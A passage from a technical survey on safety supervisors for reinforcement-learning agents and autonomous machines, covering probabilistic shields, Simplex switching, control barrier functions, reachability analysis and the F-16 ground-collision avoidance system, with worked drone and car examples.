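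The calculation needs a horizon because a small chance of a crash in every hour becomes a near certainty over an endless flight. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest using the mission time or the expected battery life. A horizon that is too short misses dangers that develop slowly. Jansen and colleagues' shield for the arcade game Pac-Man looked ten steps ahead, and with three or four ghosts in the maze, it could not stop them from surrounding the character before the game was finished.

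*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives a small example that can be pictured as a drone flight. The drone passes two buildings and then lands. At each building it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut that ends in a crash 10% of the time. The landing also fails 10% of the time, whatever the drone did before.

At the second building, the detour leaves only the landing risk, 0.1. The shortcut has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The numbers are the same at the first building, because the calculation assumes the drone will take the detour at the second. With a threshold of 0.2, the shield allows every action. With 0.15, it allows only the detours. With 0.05, it allows none, because the landing alone is too risky.

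Shield designers handle this last case in several ways. Koenighofer and colleagues mention taking a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the action closest to the threshold and any others whose risk is within a set distance of it. These rules leave the agent with an action to take, but the threshold no longer limits the risk in that state.

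Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem with a relative threshold. Their shield allows action a if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes. At δ = 1 nothing riskier passes, and at δ = 0 everything does. For the drone, δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut, since 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is below 0.1, and δ = 0.6 blocks it.

A shield that compares risks by their ratio can allow very risky actions and block nearly safe ones. With δ = 0.6, it allows an action with a risk of 0.9 if the safest alternative has a risk of 0.8, but blocks a risk of 0.001 if the safest alternative has a risk of 0.0001. If the safest action has no risk, it blocks every action that carries any risk. Heck and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where every test problem had a zero-risk policy and the relative shield allowed no risky choice for any δ they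 could set.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

With the threshold at 0.2, the shield allows the drone to take both shortcuts because each has a risk of 0.19 when the shield checks it. If the drone takes both, the probability that the flight ends badly is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the threshold. With ten buildings, it would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 0.69, though the shield would still allow every action.

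The gap has two causes. The risk calculation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible later, but the shield doesn't make it do so. The shield also keeps no record of past risks, so it treats a drone that has survived a shortcut as if the drone had never taken one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes leaving out this record as a deliberate choice that keeps the computation manageable. Koenighofer and colleagues also accept the omission, arguing that shields with memory are hard to compute and block actions because of past risks that did no harm.

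One fix is to assume the worst about later choices instead of the best. The first shortcut then has a risk of 0.271 and is blocked, the second has a risk of 0.19 and is allowed, and the risk of the whole flight stays under 0.2. But with a limit of 0.15, both actions at the first building are blocked, even though taking both detours would carry a risk of 0.1. Jansen and colleagues rejected this version because it can leave the agent without any action.

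Another fix is to carry a risk allowance from step to step. The drone starts with 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it may enter the second stage with an allowance b that satisfies 0.1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.2, so b is at most 0.111. The second shortcut requires 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the drone takes the first detour, it keeps the full 0.2 and may take the second shortcut. *ProSh* (2025) similarly makes risk part of the state. *RECREG* sets a budget for each step in advance. If the budgets add up to at most ε, and the backup policy meets the limit from every starting state, the risk of the whole run is at most ε. For an endless run with ε = 0.1, the budgets could be 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on.

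Heck and colleagues prove that no repair can keep both guarantees of the classical shield. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, and in each room it can choose a safe action or one that is certain to end in disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one room, either the left or the right, has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. A policy that chooses it in both rooms has a risk of 1.

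Suppose the agent is in the left room and picks the fatal action. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable policy that would have avoided the fatal action in the right room. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action in the right room, and so interferes with policies that pick it only there. Whether a policy is acceptable depends on every path through the game, but the shield observes only one. A similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that both guarantees hold at a limit of exactly 0.

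A designer therefore has to decide where the agent may take risks. Heck and colleagues propose basing this decision on a log of the agent's past choices. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through the log and adds each choice to the allowed set if the worst policy that the enlarged set permits still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. The method can also learn during operation, but it can update the shield only between episodes. If it updated mid-episode, it would permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would be 1.

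The tests used small simulated problems with known models. In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. The classical shield removed all risk but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A per-step threshold on the difference between an action's risk and the smallest available risk allowed every choice and left the crash probability at 0.24. The shield built from the log allowed 66% of choices and brought the probability to exactly 0.2. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, the per-step threshold again left the probability of a bad outcome unchanged, at 0.479. These results suggest that a per-step threshold does not guarantee safety over a whole mission, even when the model is perfect.

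### Computing the shield during operation

The methods described so far check every state in advance, including many that the agent will never visit, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues moved the calculation to run time in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method suits agents that make decisions only now and then. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. In the meantime, the shield builds a small model of what could happen next and calculates the risk of each turn the robot could take at the next junction before the robot arrives.

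Other robots keep moving in the meantime, so the model must include every position they might reach by then. If one of them commits to a route before the shielded robot arrives, the shield can drop that robot's other routes and recalculate. The horizon should be longer than the distance between neighbouring junctions.

The method has no upper limit on computing time, so it is usable only where the robot can safely wait for a late answer. This rules out a car at speed or an aircraft. The method also fails when the robot must make a decision at every step, because there is no spare time between decisions and the model of the near future becomes too large.

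### Other agents

A shield needs some assumption about how other agents behave, and its guarantee depends on whether the model is probabilistic or a game. In a game, a second drone may do anything the abstraction permits, including trying to cause a collision. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes how to turn a probabilistic model into a game by replacing chance events with an opponent's choices.

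Jansen and colleagues instead estimated how likely each ghost in Pac-Man was to take each turn, given roughly where the player was. They counted the turns in small mazes and divided by the totals to get probabilities that they could reuse in larger mazes. Using probabilities permits more actions, but the calculated risks are wrong if the ghosts start behaving differently.

To save computation, they also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results as if they were independent events. This can understate the danger. If two ghosts close in from opposite ends of a corridor, each one's separate risk is low because the player could escape it by running towards the other, even though the player is actually trapped.

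### When the state is uncertain

The shields described so far require the agent's exact state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) replaces the state with the belief support, the set of all states that fit the observations and actions so far. The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow is winning. Suppose a drone in fog may be in either of two cells. If flying north is safe only from the first and flying east only from the second, the shield allows neither, and the drone has to hover.

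Updating the belief support requires only a list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. For a rule that only forbids states, the list must include every transition that occurs, but it may also include some that never do. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the list must be exact, because a transition that never occurs could be mistaken for part of a route to the goal.

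A model with just 20 states can have more than a million belief supports, because any non-empty subset of the states could be one. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the size of these subsets by building the shield from smaller, connected shields.

Ignoring probabilities can make a shield useless when sensors make rare mistakes. For example, an aircraft might use a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. If the camera ever confuses left and right, both sides stay in the belief support, and steering in either direction may look unsafe. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled data to estimate a range for each error rate. These ranges give a set of possible beliefs about where the aircraft is. Their shield allows an action only if, under every belief in the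 set, a shield that knew the true state would allow it with at least a chosen probability.

For example, suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be on either side and the camera reports "left". The probability of this report, estimated from the data, is 90% to 97% when the aircraft is on the left and 2% to 10% when it is on the right. The probability that the aircraft is on the left is then between 0.90/(0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90 and 0.97/(0.97 + 0.02) = 0.98. If steering right is safe only from the left side, a shield with a threshold of 0.85 allows it, but a shield with a threshold of 0.95 does not, because the probability could be as low as 0.90.

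This guarantee covers a limited number of steps and depends on the true error rates lying inside the estimated ranges. Weather or lighting missing from the data could push the rates outside those ranges. The version with a proof was also too slow for the largest of Scarbro and Mangal's test models. The faster version samples beliefs and has no such proof.

### Richer rules and continuous quantities

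A requirement such as "the drone eventually arrives" is a liveness property, and staying in the winning region is not enough to satisfy it. A drone with unlimited power could circle forever without making its goal unreachable. The shield would have to intervene at some point, but at any given moment the agent might still be about to reach the goal by itself. Carr and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent keeps trying every allowed action in any state it visits again and again, as an exploring learner does. The agent then reaches the goal with probability 1, though there is no limit on how long it takes.

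Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, drop that assumption. Their shield takes a finished policy's action probabilities and shifts them towards actions that make progress on the goal. An engineer sets the strength of the shift and can raise it during operation, for instance when a robot's battery is low and it must reach its charger. If the agent can get from any state in the winning region to any other, the engineer can make the loss of reward arbitrarily small by weakening the shift. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles a restricted class of formulas with liveness goals, and its shield allows exactly the transitions that preserve the winning region.

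Limits on speed or acceleration raise a different difficulty because they depend on several consecutive positions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) calculates speed and acceleration from the differences between these positions. If s_t is the position at step t and each step takes one time unit, speed is s_t − s_{t−1} and acceleration is s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}. For example, a car might be moving along numbered cells towards a wall at cell 10, with a speed that can drop by at most 1 at each step. If its last two positions were 3 and 6, it can continue to 8 and 9 and stop. If they were 4 and 7, it must go on to at least 9 and then 10, where it hits the wall. Whether the car is safe at cell 7 therefore depends on its previous position.

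The solution is to play the game on short histories instead of single positions. Cano and colleagues prove that the shield must in general remember two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration, three to enforce a limit on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and so on. With 100 cells, there are a million possible histories of three positions. Their algorithm reduces the work by solving the game for the speed limit first and discarding every history that breaks it before considering acceleration.

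All these games have finitely many states, while water levels and joint angles vary continuously. Koenighofer and colleagues list two ways to handle continuous variables. One uses an extended temporal logic, LTL modulo theories, whose formulas can compare numbers directly instead of relying on true-or-false labels. The other divides the continuous range into cells and treats each cell as a state. To keep the guarantee, the shield can then allow an action in a cell only if the action is safe from every point in that cell. Each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so a six-joint arm, with six angles and six speeds each cut into ten intervals, has 10¹² cells.

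## How do safety controllers work for machines that move continuously?

To avoid so many cells, control engineers usually keep the quantities continuous and work from the machine's equations of motion, which describe how each command changes its position and speed. A supervisor can use these equations to calculate whether the machine could still stop, turn or climb in time.

Consider a car 12 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second (5 m/s²). Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so this car needs 10 metres to stop. Its spare distance is

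h = d − v²/10,

where d is the distance to the wall. Here h is 2 metres. The safe set contains every state in which h is at least zero, and at exactly zero the car can still stop just as it reaches the wall. Several methods can keep h from going negative. They differ in how early they intervene and in what an engineer has to work out beforehand.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller and a trusted backup with a monitor that watches for imminent violations and a switch that sends one controller's command to the machine. For the car, the backup can simply be full braking. The design is still in use. For example, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that rely on large general-purpose AI models.

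Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, base the switching rule on a recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup will keep the machine safe. The untrusted controller's command goes through if the machine will still be in that region one time step later. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Suppose the car's monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the policy's action is always to coast. After one step the car would be 11 metres from the wall at the same speed, with h = 1, so the switch allows it. After a second step it would be 10 metres away with h = 0, the lowest value allowed. A third step would leave 9 metres for a stop that takes 10, so the switch rejects it and brakes fully. The car comes to rest two seconds later, touching the wall, so a real design would add a buffer.

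The monitor can also skip the prediction and assume the worst command. If the car can accelerate at 5 m/s² as well as brake, full acceleration for 0.1 seconds would use up 2.05 metres of spare distance. The car has only 2 metres to spare, so this monitor would brake at once, even though the policy has only proposed coasting. Phan and colleagues list this method alongside simulating the proposed command for one step. Assuming the worst command needs less computation but overrides the policy more often.

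The monitor has to check whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the next command. Simulating the untrusted controller for a few seconds and switching to the backup if the simulation ends in a crash is unsafe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state example, in which the untrusted controller moves the system into a state that is not itself forbidden, but from which both controllers lead to a forbidden one. Simulating further ahead does not help in general, because the path from the point of no return to the crash can be longer than any fixed horizon. The paper also reports simulated driving and flying scenarios in which switches based on the untrusted controller's predicted path violated safety.

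Switching at the edge of the recoverable region is safe, but it can rule out harmless behaviour because the region depends on the backup. For example, a drone's backup might always climb straight up. Under a bridge, that backup would hit the bridge from below, so the switch never lets the drone fly there, even if the policy could do so safely. Miller and colleagues construct a similar case in which the untrusted controller could run safely forever, but the switch never lets it act. A better backup enlarges the region, and so does having several backups to choose from.

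### Writing the safe set down or simulating the backup

The formula for h lets the monitor check the car's safety with one line of arithmetic. Hobbs and colleagues call this the explicit approach, because engineers write the safe set down before the machine runs. The implicit approach needs no formula for the whole set. At each step, the monitor simulates the backup from the state that the proposed command would produce, and accepts the command if two conditions hold:

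- the simulated path avoids every forbidden state for a fixed time T, and
- the path ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, called the backup set.

The second condition, that the path must end with the car at rest, is needed because the simulation covers only a limited time. Suppose the car is 9 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and the monitor simulates one second of full braking. The car covers 7.5 metres without hitting anything, but it is then 1.5 metres from the wall, still moving at 5 metres per second, and needs 2.5 metres to stop. The second condition rules out this path because the car is still moving when the simulation ends.

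Cars and hovering drones can use "at rest in a clear place" as a backup set. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup set may consist of circles it can fly safely for as long as necessary. Hobbs and colleagues give a spacecraft example in which one craft must stay at least half a kilometre from another. Certain relative orbits carry the first craft around the second indefinitely with its engines off, and those that stay far enough away form the backup set. The supervisor accepts a command only if an optimisation program finds a safe path from the resulting state to one of these orbits.

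For the car, both approaches give the same answers, because the formula is the exact result of simulating full braking. For more complex machines, finding a large safe set in advance can be intractable, and the sets that engineers do find may be much smaller than the largest possible one. Simulating one manoeuvre is usually still feasible, and if an obstacle moves, the monitor only has to update the simulation. However, the effect of small model errors grows as the manoeuvre gets longer, and a simulation that checks positions only at separate moments can miss a collision that happens between them.

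Designers can combine the two approaches by computing a larger backup set in advance, which shortens the manoeuvre that the monitor has to simulate. Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated point mass whose controller kept accelerating it towards an obstacle, with ten updates a second. The written-down set and the simulated backup produced almost the same behaviour.

### Checking plans instead of verifying the backup

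Classical Simplex depends on a backup that engineers have verified in advance, but verification is difficult when the best available backup is a neural network or a complex optimisation program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The backup is allowed to be wrong because a trusted checker tests each of its plans before the machine relies on it.

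At every step, the policy proposes a command and the backup builds a plan that starts with it. The checker simulates the plan or, if the machine's behaviour is uncertain, computes all the states the plan could lead to. If the plan is safe forever, the checker stores it and the machine carries out its first command. Otherwise, the machine carries out the next command of the plan stored earlier. Checking that a plan is safe forever is practical because its last command repeats indefinitely, as when a parked car holds its brakes.

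The car's first plan is to coast for one step, then brake and stay put. This would stop the car a metre short of the wall, so the checker accepts it. The checker also accepts the next plan, which would stop the car exactly at the wall. A third plan that begins with coasting would hit the wall, so the car continues with the second plan, whose next command is to brake.

The stored plan also protects the machine when the computer is slow. If the checker can't finish in time, it abandons the check and the machine follows the stored plan for another step. Similarly, Thumm and Althoff's robot arm fell back on the stop its supervisor had verified one step earlier.

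Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the policy and the backup propose, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. Miller and colleagues classify the method more cautiously, as safe only if the backup can recover from every state that counts as safe. The proof doesn't require that condition, because the checker accepts only plans that are safe forever. It does require a model accurate enough to show that a plan stays safe forever, and some machines have no simple manoeuvre they can safely repeat forever.

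A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The supervisor never overrides the policy if every proposed command leaves a way to stay safe, the backup always finds a safe continuation when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real backups and checkers do not fully meet these conditions, so overrides can result from a poor backup as well as from a dangerous policy.

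In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft start around a circle and cross to the other side. When neural networks steered the aircraft without the checker, there was a collision. With the checker, all the aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, and their paths came to resemble traffic on a roundabout.

### Giving control back to the policy

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup controller in the original Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. That may be acceptable for a machine that can abandon its task, but a delivery robot would make no more deliveries after its first override. Their Neural Simplex Architecture adds reverse switching, which returns control to the policy.

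Returning control to the policy too early can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule for handing control back than for taking it away. One version simulates the policy for the next T steps and hands control back only if no step would trigger another switch. A simpler version waits until the machine is at least a chosen distance from the switching boundary. They used the simulation for a pendulum and an artificial pancreas, and the distance rule for a rover driving among obstacles. The values of T and the distance made little difference in their experiments. Neither affects the safety guarantee, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the policy returns.

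The policy can also improve while the safety controller runs the machine. In what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode, the policy outputs commands that the machine does not carry out. A simulator predicts the effect of each command, and the learning algorithm adds a large penalty if the command would have been unrecoverable. This training focuses on situations that the machine actually encounters, which the original training may have covered thinly.

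### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch takes the car from coasting to full braking in a single step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that abrupt switching can wear out a machine's motors and make passengers uncomfortable. A filter built from a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gradually.

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. It must also leave the machine at least one available command that satisfies

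dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

in every safe state. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the simplest choice is a constant rate multiplied by h. The condition limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The margin may fall quickly when it is large, must fall more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not fall at all when it reaches zero. A machine that starts with a positive margin therefore never ends up with a negative one.

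For the car, if b is the braking, the margin changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v + vb/5 = −10 + 2b.

With a rate of 1 per second and a margin of 2 metres, the condition is −10 + 2b ≥ −2, so b must be at least 4 m/s². The filter brakes at 80% of full strength in a state where the Simplex switch lets the car coast for another 0.2 seconds.

If the policy keeps commanding the car to coast, the required braking rises to about 4.4 m/s² and then eases off. After two seconds the car is half a metre from the wall and moving at 1.4 m/s. It then creeps closer without touching the wall.

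The engineer chooses how early the filter acts by setting a rate, r. In this state, the car must brake at 5 − r m/s² or more, so a rate of 2 requires braking of at least 3 m/s², and a rate of 5 allows the car to coast. Raising the rate makes the filter intervene later, when the car is closer to danger, and more abruptly.

Many machines have several motors, so the filter has to choose several commands together. It can do this quickly if the equations of motion have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u is the list of commands. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, and projection, which picks the safe command closest to the proposal, becomes

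minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_p is the policy's proposal and ∇h gives the change in h for a small change in each part of the state. The commands must also stay within the motors' limits. Mathematicians call this a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second. For the car, a proposal to coast becomes braking of 4, and a proposal to brake at 4.5 goes through unchanged.

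Not every measure of danger works as a barrier function. The distance d alone would not work, because its rate of change is −v, which no braking command can change at that instant. The filter would have nothing to adjust. Extensions called high-order barrier functions handle such cases by including further derivatives.

A barrier function must also account for the machine's physical limits. If the engineer assumed the car could brake at 8 m/s² when it could only brake at 5 m/s², the filter would eventually need more braking than the car has, and the quadratic program would have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for this situation.

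Finding a suitable h is the main difficulty. Sometimes one comes from physics. For example, a spinning spacecraft keeps the same rotational energy when its thrusters are off, so under a cap on that energy, keeping them off is always safe. For machines whose equations are polynomials, a computer can search for barrier functions automatically, with a moderate to high amount of computation. Engineers can also apply barrier conditions to points along a simulated backup manoeuvre, so they don't need to write down a large safe set. The filter must then calculate how each of those points would move if the current state changed slightly, so the backup's commands have to vary smoothly with the state.

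The Robotarium, a laboratory where people control a group of small robots by submitting code over the internet, uses barrier filters to prevent collisions. Checking every program in advance would take its operators too long. The filters treat each program as a black box and change its commands only as much as necessary, so users still see roughly the experiment they designed. Hobbs and colleagues note that the robots' planning model is simple enough for engineers to write down the safe set directly, which is not true of most aircraft or walking robots.

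### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter replaces the fixed backup manoeuvre with a search over many possible ones. At each step, it plans the next N commands by solving

minimise ‖u₀ − u_p‖² over u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1},

subject to three requirements: the planned states follow the machine's equations of motion, none of them is forbidden, and the last one lies in a backup set. The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter plans again at the next step. The later commands need not resemble anything the policy would do. Their purpose is to prove that the machine can still reach safety after u₀.

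If the car's policy commands full acceleration of 5 m/s², the Simplex switch responds with full braking, because after 0.1 seconds of that acceleration the car could no longer stop in time. The predictive filter picks the nearest command that still allows a stop, which reduces the acceleration to about 4.8 m/s². The car then has to brake fully from the next step on. This is the smallest possible change to the current command, but it makes the ride uncomfortable. A designer who wants smoother behaviour can add a penalty for harsh commands later in the plan.

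Once the filter has found one plan, it can always make another from it, as long as the model is exact. It drops the command the machine has just carried out, keeps the rest, and adds a command that holds the machine in the backup set. If the optimisation fails or takes too long, the machine can follow this plan instead. Hobbs and colleagues note that model predictive control, a common method that replans over a short horizon at every step, uses safe end states in the same way.

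The search can find escape routes that a single backup would miss, such as steering around the wall. But the calculation is much larger than the barrier filter's quadratic program because it includes every command in the plan. When the equations of motion are nonlinear, the optimiser may settle on a poor plan or find no plan even when one exists.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for finding the largest safe set without relying on a fixed backup. It assigns each state a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the machine will have from that state onward under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. The safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least zero.

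With no disturbances, the best way for the car to keep away from the wall is to brake fully, which stops it h metres short. V therefore equals h while the car is moving towards the wall, which is 2 metres in the example. The braking formula already describes the largest safe set.

For most machines, nobody can work out V by hand, so a computer calculates it by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation backwards in time. The method resembles the game that produces a shield, with disturbances as the opponent, but V changes continuously from state to state. A Simplex switch can then use the stored V as its monitor, and a filter can use the slope of V to choose commands.

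The standard method stores V at the points of a grid, which in practice limits it to about six state variables. The car has two, distance and speed, so 50 points along each make 2,500 grid points. Six variables need 50⁶, or about 16 billion, which take 125 gigabytes to store at 8 bytes per value. A seventh variable raises this to more than 6 terabytes, and the computer has to update the values repeatedly. Miller and colleagues' simulation of two aircraft among obstacles has 21 variables, and their simulation of a small fleet has 30.

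Engineers can sometimes split a machine into smaller parts and solve each separately, or use neural networks to approximate V. Splitting gives an exact answer only when the parts interact in limited ways, and a neural network's approximation has to be checked before it can support a guarantee.

### What the guarantees assume

All these methods need a model of the machine, but they use it differently.

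| Method | What the model must predict correctly | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a written-down safe set | One step of the proposed command; the backup's behaviour in the safe set | Evaluating a formula |
| Simplex with a simulated backup | One step of the proposed command and the whole backup manoeuvre | One simulation |
| Black-box Simplex | Every plan the checker accepts | Building and checking a plan |
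| Barrier filter | How fast the safety margin changes under each command | A small quadratic program |
| Predictive filter | Every step of the chosen plan | A larger optimisation |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Motion throughout the grid, under the worst disturbance | Looking up a stored value |

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car needs 12.5 metres to stop but has only 12, so no supervisor can prevent the collision. The car hits the wall at 2 m/s if the barrier filter brakes hard from the start, and at about 4.5 m/s if the Simplex switch lets it coast for 0.2 seconds first. Neither supervisor's guarantee covers this case, though braking earlier makes the collision less severe.

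Engineers can allow for a disturbance if they know how large it can get. Suppose a slope might speed the car up or slow it down by up to 0.5 m/s². The car can then count on only 4.5 m/s² of braking, which reduces the margin from 2 metres to about 0.9. To meet the barrier condition even on the worst slope, the filter must brake at 4.6 m/s² instead of 4. Hobbs and colleagues show that if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides, the filter only needs to check the corners. A supervisor that simulates a backup must replace its single path with a set that contains every path the disturbances could cause. For many systems, one simulation of a model twice the size gives a box around all the possible states.

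Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state, but a sensor error can make the switch brake too late. Suppose the car's speedometer reads 10 metres per second when the true speed is 10.5. The Simplex switch lets the car coast for one step and then brakes 10.95 metres from the wall. The car needs just over 11 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. A monitor that allowed for a speed error of 0.5 metres per second would have braked at once and stopped the car in time. The engineer therefore needs a reliable limit on the sensor's error as well as readings that are accurate on average.

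**Timing.** The barrier condition applies at every instant, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. With its rate set to 10 per second, the condition permits the example car to accelerate at 5 m/s². If the computer holds that command for 0.1 seconds, the margin falls from 2 metres to −0.05. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 0.7 m/s. A lower rate or more frequent updates would prevent this. Methods that check a whole time step avoid this error, but they must finish their calculation before the step begins. At 10 m/s, the car travels a metre during a delay of 0.1 seconds.

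### A fielded example: fighter aircraft that avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, is a Simplex design with a simulated backup. The human pilot is the untrusted controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if this manoeuvre began now and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path would enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system takes over. Before it does, it prompts the pilot to act, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain and then hands control back.

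Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The recovery must not begin during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

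Researchers in 1995 studied how late the system should act by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery could still avoid the ground. An automatic recovery that begins within those 1.5 seconds does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

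Shapiro reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 evaluation flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on the newer F-35 in 2019. Wetsig's Air Force Research Laboratory article, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, says the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots as of its latest confirmed rescue in July 2020. Flying into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, a figure that Weber (2024) also gives in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

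This is strong evidence that a monitor and a simple backup can work for years on a fast, complex machine, but weaker evidence that they would work for a learning agent. A trained pilot rarely flies at the ground and so rarely needs the system, while an exploring agent may reach the edge of the safe set thousands of times.

Protecting an aircraft from several dangers is harder, because the right response to one can cause another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, this design may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. An integrated supervisor can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

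The Air Force Research Laboratory flight-tested an integrated system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions in 2017. Wetsig reports that the algorithms were ready for service but the aircraft lacked a suitable data link. An aircraft can avoid the ground using only its own position and a map, but to avoid another jet it must also receive that jet's position and speed quickly and in encrypted form.

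## What can supervise an agent when no reliable model exists?

The F-16's ground-avoidance system works because engineers have a terrain map and know how the aircraft responds when it pulls up. Many learning agents work without such a model. For example, nobody may know how slippery a warehouse floor is, or the agent may have only a camera image. The supervisor then has to learn some of what it needs from data. In general, the less engineers know beforehand, the weaker the safety guarantee and the more harm the learning itself can do.

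### Known outcomes, unknown probabilities

Engineers often know what can happen after an action but not how often it happens. In the earlier drone example, a shortcut past a building ended in a crash 10% of the time. If engineers who don't know this figure simulate the shortcut 100 times, they have about a 6% chance of seeing five or fewer crashes. If the crash limit is 6%, a shield that relies on an observed rate of 5% allows the shortcut, although the true risk is 10%. With 50 such actions to estimate, the probability that at least one looks this safe by luck is about 95%.

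*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range. Five crashes in 100 flights give a 95% range of 1.6% to 11.3%. The method computes the shield using the worst value in every range, so the shield blocks the shortcut. More data narrows the ranges. Ten crashes in 100 flights give 4.9% to 17.6%, and 100 crashes in 1,000 give 8.2% to 12.0%. With a limit of 15%, the shield would block the shortcut after 100 flights and allow it after 1,000.

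The guarantee is statistical. With a confidence the engineer chooses, all the ranges contain the true probabilities, and if they do, every policy the shield permits meets the limit. The limit applies to the whole run, because the shield carries a risk allowance from step to step.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields in two versions each of three simulated tasks, which were media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, and set the overall confidence at 95%. Shields built from probability ranges met the required safety probability. Shields built from observed rates often fell short of it with small and moderate samples, though agents using them often earned good rewards. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With enough data, the agents earned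 nearly as much reward as they did under a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to reveal rare violations, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

This sampling needs a simulator in which engineers can try every action in every state, however dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead builds its ranges from records of an earlier policy, so learning the shield causes no new harm. Engineers must still know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. An action the earlier policy never tried gets the widest possible range, and the shield will usually block it if any possible outcome is dangerous. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases.

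### Updating the shield during training

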